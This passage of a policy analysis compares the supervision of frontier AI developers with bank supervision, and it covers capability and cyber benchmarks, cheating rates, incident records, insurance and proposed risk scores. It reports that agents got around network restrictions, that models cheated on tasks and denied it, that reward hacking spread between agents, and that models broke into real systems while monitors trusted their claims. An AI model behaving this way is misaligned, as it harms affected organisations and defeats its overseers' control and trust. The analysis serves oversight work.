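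Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors relevant to risk, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, and whether anyone can explain the result. Examiners have no common unit for weighing these factors. For example, they may have to compare a system that might wrongly close ten customers' accounts for good with one that might charge 10,000 customers a fee that the bank could refund the next day. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but the OCC expects examiners to apply their own judgement to each bank.

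Examiners have little new authority to act when they think an AI agent has too much freedom. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. To issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), they must still usually connect the agent's freedom to material financial harm at the bank.

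Human oversight is easier to assess in numbers. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Suppose an agent releases 500 payments an hour, each of up to $10,000, and the person watching needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it. Calculating the maximum loss doesn't require knowing how likely the agent is to fail. It could send about 83 bad payments in those ten minutes, worth at most $830,000. Lowering the limit to $1,000 per payment would cut the maximum loss to $83,000.

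This is probably the most useful idea here for supervising AI developers, because it replaces an unknown probability with a limit that an examiner can check. An examiner could ask which systems a developer's own agents can reach, how fast they can act, and how long staff would take to stop them. But the calculation holds only if the agent cannot get around the limit, and OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions before they reached Hugging Face's systems. Unlike the loss on a payment, the damage there also had no maximum dollar amount.

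## What can be measured about an AI developer's risk

A supervisor can set a dollar limit on an agent's payments, but not on most of what an AI developer does. Developers and outside testers publish other measurements, including the length of the tasks a model can finish, how often it cheats, and how much it costs to break into a network using a model. Some of these could already help a supervisor, but none can serve the purpose of a capital ratio.

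### Four tests of a useful measure

The best measures of bank risk meet four tests, at least roughly. They have a common unit, since a dollar lost on a mortgage reduces capital as much as a dollar lost to fraud. Supervisors can add them up across a bank's activities, auditors and examiners can check them, and they have a record of predicting failure.

The main AI measures do much worse.

| Measure | Common unit | Adds up across activities | Outsiders can check it | Has predicted failure |
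|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's capital ratio | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Length of task a model can finish | In part | No | Mostly | No |
| Success at breaking into test networks | In part | No | Yes | Too early to say |
| How often a model cheats | In part | No | In part | Too early to say |
| Recorded incidents | No | Only as a count | With inside access | Too early to say |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | With inside access | Weakly at best |

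### How long a task a model can finish

METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

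Equal increases in an AI model's time horizon do not represent equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which means the same amount anywhere on the scale. A supervisor could use horizons to rank models, but could not conclude that a model with a 20-hour horizon is twice as dangerous as one with a 10-hour horizon.

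The figures are also imprecise. Cotra (March 2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR then had too few tasks hard enough for the model. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human task times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

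Models do worse on untidy work. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Naam compared benchmark time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam converted the benchmark figures from a general index of ability, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that the conversion probably doesn't explain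 all of it.

These results matter more for forecasts of AI's usefulness than for forecasts of its dangers. A model that fails two times in three is a poor substitute for an employee, but an attacker can still use it by retrying until an attempt succeeds.

### What a model can break into

Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring what a supervisor wants to know. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

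Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because the network had no defenders working to stop the attack and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not reflect what the public can do with them.

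The $168 cost is probably the most useful number here, because a supervisor, an insurer and a criminal would all understand it the same way. But it measures only the attacker's expense, not the victim's loss. The success rate is no longer informative, because a test that one model always fails and its successors always pass cannot show how much the next model has improved.

The earlier model looked less alarming in another company's test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* grades its challenges by difficulty and asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. It did better on the hard challenges than the medium, so Irregular's grades evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. A supervisor would have no obvious way to combine these percentages with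 AISI's.

The strength of a developer's safeguards can also be measured. OpenAI tested attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks and found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may close the account first, so the true odds could be much higher or lower.

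### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling them the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the organisers' standard harness and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes the 100% result as needing a special set-up. The gap was larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with OpenAI's (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

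Small changes to how a model is run can greatly affect its test scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that, without any retraining, one setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and the other condensed its history when it grew too long.

Both scores are legitimate. A common harness is fairer for comparing developers, but a supervisor worried about danger should care more about the higher score, because customers and attackers will use the best harness they can find. Requiring both would make sense, much as banks report two capital ratios. The higher score would still be only a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better harness.

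Models may also recognise a test and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. The results below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

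| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are too large to be chance, and a supervisor could reasonably ask SpaceX and Google to explain them. But Google's models range from 8% to 63%, so a single rate for the company would depend on which models its customers use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

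Measured rates of cheating can differ widely depending on how auditors look for it. Earlier audits of a set of hacking tests called Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Excluding those successes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, so undetected cheating can also inflate measures of ability. Telling the models that cheating would mean automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

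Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni proposes planting shortcuts in the task so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This works for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested on cyber tasks in July cheated, and most would not admit it.

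Cheating rates can't simply be added up across agents either, because agents copy each other, as Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a developer ran a million tasks a day at a rate of 0.8%, multiplication would predict 8,000 cases of cheating. But the rate for one agent working alone could be a poor guide to thousands running together, just as a bank's loans are riskier than they look if one default sets off others.

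### What incident records add

Incident records are the closest equivalent AI developers have to a bank's loss records. The fullest account so far is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

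The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on how thoroughly it searched. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic then realised it had missed some transcripts and found a fourth incident, involving one more run. Finally, it searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

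These figures are consistent with very different failure rates. Six runs in 141,000 is about one in 24,000, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But most of the 481 million runs gave the model neither an open connection nor a reason to attack anyone. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. To turn any of these rates into a forecast, a supervisor would need to know how often such conditions will arise.

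The assessment also gives reason to doubt other measures. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. One type of monitor would have missed the worst incident even afterwards, because it accepted the model's written claim that its target was simulated. Anthropic also relied too heavily on what the models wrote when it first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. METR is now investigating independently under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

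Public reports are more numerous but less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the total will rise as more people use agents, even if each agent behaves better. A developer that searches its records carefully will also report more incidents than a less careful one. A supervisor should therefore set rules for how developers search their records before comparing their counts, and should give more weight to a new cause of incidents than to a higher total.

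### Compute and other inputs

Training compute does best on the first three tests. It has a clear unit, the number of operations, and a supervisor can add up a developer's training runs and check the total against chips, electricity bills and logs. But it is a weak measure of harm. OpenAI tripled a model's score without any more training, and a supervisor cannot tell from compute whether a model cheats or whether its developer can stop it.

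Other inputs are easier to connect to safety. Examiners could count how many people can copy a model's weights, what share of internal agents the company monitors, and how many minutes staff need to shut an agent down. These figures measure precautions rather than danger, but a developer can improve them when an examiner asks, which it can't do with most of the test scores above.

### Estimating the harm itself

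A supervisor who wants a figure in dollars or lives has to model the steps between an AI system's abilities and the damage. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, proposed a way to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Analysts break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step and the harm at the end. They do this for the scenario with and without AI help, and run thousands of simulations to see how the uncertainties combine. A companion report has nine such models for cyberattacks, in which human experts, and AI systems simulating experts, estimated how a given benchmark score would change each step.

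Here is a simplified chain, with invented numbers, for criminals who use one developer's model to attack medium-sized companies. Each 90% uncertainty range runs from one third of the central estimate to three times that estimate.

| Step | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts in a year | 1,000 | 330 to 3,000 |
| Chance of getting past the model's safeguards | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
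| Chance of then entering the network | 20% | 6.7% to 60% |
| Chance of then doing serious damage | 20% | 6.7% to 60% |
| Loss from each successful attack | $5 million | $1.7 million to $15 million |
| Total loss in a year | $20 million | $1.7 million to $230 million |

The central estimate is four successful attacks costing $5 million each, or $20 million in total. If the errors in the five estimates behind this figure are independent, some will cancel out, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way. The average over all the simulations would then be about $60 million, three times the central estimate, because the worst outcomes are much larger than the rest. If experts are too optimistic by a factor of three on all five estimates, the loss is almost $5 billion. A supervisor would have to decide which of these figures to use.

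Estimates of how much a precaution reduces risk are more reliable than estimates of the total risk. OpenAI measured an improvement in safeguards that cut the share of attackers who got through from 41% to 8.5%. If real attackers fare as the test attackers did and do not switch to another model, this improvement reduces the expected loss by almost four-fifths, whatever the right values for the other steps in the estimate. A supervisor could therefore use the estimate to decide which precaution is worth most, even without trusting the total.

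The method has two serious weaknesses. First, the AI estimates rest mostly on opinion, whereas nuclear engineers, who use similar chains, have failure rates for thousands of pumps and valves. The estimates also depend on benchmarks that may mislead. SaferAI's group used Cybench, on which auditors have found models cheating. Second, analysts can only model scenarios they have thought of. For example, Anthropic had never tested the situation that led to trouble, a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

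### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

The leading developers have safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Most of these thresholds are defined in words, not numbers. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the "Critical" level for cyberattacks covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to models that help attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. To apply these thresholds, someone must judge what counts as "many" or "severe".

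OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and released it with safeguards. AISI thought its own results supported the rating, so an outsider can at least test a threshold defined in words. But OpenAI and AISI could easily have disagreed, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra has the same rating and solved none of Irregular's elite challenges.

Most of the numerical thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for AI that lets a generation of progress happen in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one for AI that fits two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

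Regulators and developers can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been crossed. In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A threshold of a doubling falls in the middle of that range. The comparison periods also differ, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Banks also dispute how to value assets, but their totals rarely differ from their auditors' by a factor of two.

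Company thresholds also differ from capital requirements in what they measure. The thresholds describe what a model can do, but the expected harm also depends on who can use it, how well safeguards work and how well others have prepared.

### A scorecard for a developer

A supervisor could still put this evidence into a scorecard like CAMELS, the confidential rating that bank examiners use. One possible version has ten lines.

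| Line | What examiners would look at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Success rate and cost on private test networks | Measurable now |
| Safeguards | Share of attempted misuse that gets through | Measurable now |
| Agent conduct | Cheating rates, alone and in groups | Measurable now |
| Incidents | Verified cases, their severity and the time taken to notice them | Measurable now, with access |
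| Control of internal agents | Systems they can reach and time needed to stop them | Measurable now, with access |
| Security of model weights | Attempted break-ins by hired experts, and staff access | Judged by experts |
| Automation of research | Speed of progress and AI's share in it | Judged by experts |
| Management | Whether safety staff can delay a release, and past promises | Judged by experts |
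| Conduct in situations nobody has tested | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Models with very wide ranges | Unknown |

"Measurable" here means that two competent teams using the same set-up should get similar numbers. Their agreement would not show how much harm a given number implies, so experts would still have to decide which results earn a rating of 1 or 5.

Examiners should not average the scores. A developer that scored 1 on five lines and 5 on the security of its weights would average 1.7, which rounds to a satisfactory 2, even though a thief could take the model and remove its safeguards. It would be safer to let one very bad score on security or control limit how good the overall rating can be. The two unknown lines should stay on the card without a score, because leaving them out would make the assessment look more complete than it is.

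### Whether judgement is enough

Wills's case for supervising AI developers relies more on discretion than on measurement, and bank supervision partly supports this approach. CAMELS ratings have no natural unit, yet most banks that were about to fail had poor ones. Similarly, an examiner who finds that nobody at a developer can stop its agents overnight can order the company to fix this without first estimating the probability of harm.

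The opposing view is that examiners need past cases to develop good judgement. State and federal examiners graded the same banks differently even with thousands of bank failures to study, and AI examiners would start with no such record. Developers could also challenge an unfavourable judgement more easily than a finding that they had breached a limit, particularly if the law required examiners to link the judgement to likely harm, as the new bank rules do. Naam wants Anthropic and other developers to publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI has released, so that outsiders can reach their own conclusions.

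Examiners' judgement seems sufficient for inspecting a company, comparing it with its rivals and ordering particular repairs, and the measures above would better inform that judgement. It is a weaker basis for ordering a profitable developer to stop training a model, which could cost billions of dollars and would probably end up in court. It cannot support an automatic rule, like the limits on dividends when a bank's capital falls too low, because such a rule needs a number that two examiners would calculate the same way.

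## Candidates for an AI equivalent of bank capital

A supervisor that cannot set a capital ratio for an AI developer might still find a substitute. Capital covers a bank's losses and gives its owners something to lose, and supervisors treat a fall in capital as a signal to act. The candidates include money, staff and computing power reserved for safety, limits on what a model may do, and new risk scores, but each serves only some of capital's functions.

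### Why a company cannot pay for every harm

The most direct copy of a bank rule would require any company that trains frontier models to have at least, say, $50 billion of shareholders' money. This would help to pay victims and make owners more careful, but only up to a point. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for a company that owns too little to pay for the harm it causes. Such a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for.

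Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could have an accident that costs other people $1 trillion. For $5 billion a year, it could cut the yearly chance of this accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save outsiders an average of $10 billion a year, twice its cost. But the owners can lose only their $200 billion, so the precaution would save them an average of $2 billion a year. They would profit from it only if the company were worth more than $500 billion.

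Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each easily pay damages of $20 billion, but put Anthropic among the start-ups whose assets were mostly ideas and people, which are hard to turn into cash when a company fails. That description of Anthropic is already out of date, since the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed its share prospectus in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

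Anthropic had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If a disaster bankrupted it, suppliers with broken contracts would compete with the victims for whatever was left. Suppose the $131 billion was left, and suppliers claimed $400 billion and victims $100 billion. Everyone would receive 26 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $26 billion. If the law had made Anthropic deposit $50 billion of this money in a bond for victims alone, they would get all of the bond plus 18 cents on the dollar for the rest of their claims, or $59 billion in total. A bond is therefore better than an equity minimum at paying victims.

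Neither would give supervisors much warning. A bank's capital falls as its loans go bad, whereas a developer's capital can stay high while its models become more dangerous. A developer's accounts can also mislead supervisors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) gives Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 as $80.7 billion, although its cash flow was positive. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because the company's value had risen, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. An automatic rule based on losses would therefore have restricted Anthropic because investors valued it more highly.

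### Insurance, and the insurers' retreat

Congress could instead make developers buy insurance, so that many customers' premiums pay for one customer's accident. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial coverage. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to support every policy they write.

Insurance also protects owners from losses, which can make them careless. Insurers try to prevent this by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. For frontier AI, Trout expects this oversight to matter more than the money, since the largest developers could pay $20 billion themselves. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. They also underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy, and may ignore how one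 company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer that had to pay for such a disaster would have reason to correct these mistakes.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the proposal is narrow. Only a few major developers would have to buy cover, and only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialist insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Insurers elsewhere have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, and a monopoly would have less reason to do so. But developers that owned their insurer might prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, so a public examiner would have to supervise the mutual as well.

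Insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. In 2025, according to Trout, brokers still expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI mishaps seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that by July 2026 insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. That November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Lucas thought most customers had not checked for them.

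In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells insurers the evidence to price AI risks, so she benefits if they think they lack it. But Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also describes a retreat, and proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market. Allen's main aim is to prevent a lack of cover from slowing businesses' adoption of AI, rather than to make developers careful.

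Anthropic has told investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that insurance did not fully cover even a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The IPO prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

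### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

Trout has elsewhere proposed nuclear power as a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of American nuclear power plants insure each other. According to the statute's text on OpenJurist, owners of large reactors must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, then join an industry plan that collects most of its premiums only after an accident.

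The current amounts come from *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and a separate fact sheet, both by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
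| Anything further | Congress decides | Not fixed |

Suppose an accident does $8 billion of damage. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors then split the other $7.5 billion, about $79 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the share is equal for every large reactor, so a careful operator pays as much per reactor as a careless one.

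The first layer is cheap. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2024. The American Nuclear Society reports that the required cover rose from $450 million to $500 million that January. If insurers expect to profit at that price, they must think a full payout at any one site will happen less than once in 450 years. As Mehta points out, no market continuously reprices the risk that AI developers pose. Compulsory cover would create such a price, and a supervisor could treat a sudden rise in one developer's premium as a warning.

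The Act also caps the total that operators owe. It was meant partly to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and the cap leaves the public exposed to the worst accidents. The layers total about $16 billion, or 8% of the roughly $200 billion that Fukushima was expected to cost.

An AI pool could be larger, since six developers that each promised $20 billion would have $120 billion between them. But a pool of six spreads risk less well than a pool of 95. A serious accident could also scare off customers and investors across the industry, so the other five might have to pay just when they were short of money. The same fault might also affect several developers at once, as a jailbreak can.

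Other American insurers exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson system covers them. Insurers are adding exclusions for AI without a similar system in place. Copying the Price-Anderson Act for AI would also require a rule about which harms count as AI accidents. That is much easier to decide for a radiation leak than for a cyberattack that a model may have helped with.

### Reserving staff and computing power for safety

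Some proposals would have developers hold resources instead of money. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the research team never received it. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Mehta would require more budget, time and independent auditing for riskier uses of a model, rather than set one share for everyone.

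Anthropic has since moved voluntarily in this direction. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company announced it was shifting more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Requiring developers to assign a share of their researchers to safety would not compensate anyone harmed by an accident. It would also give owners little more to lose in an accident, because they pay the safety staff whether or not one happens. The research is meant to make accidents less likely, but whether it does depends on what the staff do. Suppose a developer with 1,000 researchers must assign 200 to safety. It could count 150 who already train its models to follow instructions, work that customers want anyway, and move only 50 others. An examiner could check the developer's computing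 logs and staff lists, but would still have to decide which work counts as safety.

Computing power could be a more useful reserve. A developer might have to keep a tenth of its chips free for investigating incidents, and could use them to train new models only after an examiner agreed that it had no serious incident left to explain. The reserve would then restrict the developer's business when something went wrong, somewhat as a bank's capital buffer restricts dividends. Nobody seems to have proposed this in detail, and keeping a tenth of a frontier developer's chips idle would be very expensive.

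### A margin between tested and permitted capability

A regulator could permit only models that are somewhat less capable than those a developer's safeguards can handle, just as engineers rate a bridge for less than the load that would break it. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 comes close to this. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

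Anthropic has also adopted margins of time. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest horizon grows by about 9% in 14 days and 30% in six weeks. Both margins are small compared with the measurement errors. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the true figure could have been as high as 66 hours. A margin wide enough to allow for that would set a developer back almost nine months.

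Like capital, a capability margin lets a supervisor step in when a developer has used it up, before the developer's safeguards fail. The owners would lose revenue if the supervisor held back their model, so they would have a reason to improve the safeguards early. But a developer that keeps a margin voluntarily can lose ground to rivals that don't. Anthropic warned investors that delaying a model for further tests could hurt its competitive position, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. A month later it did slow down alone, which is encouraging, though only for six weeks.

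### Mehta's three scores

Mehta's July 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt to give AI developers something like a capital requirement. It covers models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. A government coordinator would collect three scores for each model and use them to decide how tightly the developer must control it. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, and Congress could make it compulsory later.

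The first score, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. The most widely deployed model has an R of 1.

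The second score counts the hours experts have spent red-teaming the model, or trying to make it misbehave. The coordinator multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence, up to 1, and a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, permission to retrain it 0.7, use through an ordinary interface with raised limits 0.4, and ordinary use 0.2. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders that a pilot would replace.

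The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, both under deliberate pressure and on long tasks.

Mehta gives a hypothetical example in which about 400 researchers at a large developer use a model as an agent. The model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has many tools and a persistent memory but cannot release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, because it has few users but can write to a system that feeds software into the company's products. Multiplying the three figures gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵.

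The developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts the model in the top tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. A developer that discloses more can narrow the ranges and may avoid the stricter rules.

The testing record looks generous until the coordinator applies the weights.

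| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. This one has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so the developer must cut most of the model's connections to other networks, stop it from writing to the software system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Outsiders must also evaluate the model further before the coordinator reconsiders. Either shortfall alone would have led to tighter controls, but Mehta gives no equation for how much tighter, so the coordinator would need a table or its own judgement.

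Like the most important banks, the largest developers would also face stricter requirements, which would cover all their models. Controls across the industry would tighten when its models were improving unusually fast and relax when progress slowed.

### Do the scores measure what they should?

Compute is the only one of ECAR's three numbers that is fairly easy to check, but "effective" compute also has to allow for better training methods, which nobody measures precisely. The definition gives no basis for setting the example's autonomy at 0.70 rather than 0.60. Depending on which plausible values are used for autonomy and reach, ECAR could be anywhere from 1.65 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The top tier's boundary falls within this nearly fourfold range.

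Multiplying the numbers also makes very different models look equally dangerous. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, with autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.05, has an ECAR of 1.35 × 10²⁵. A model with a tenth of the compute, the same autonomy and ten times the reach has the same ECAR. The first might be a frontier agent that could steal its developer's secrets, and the second an older assistant with millions of users. There is no evidence that halving a model's reach offsets doubling its compute.

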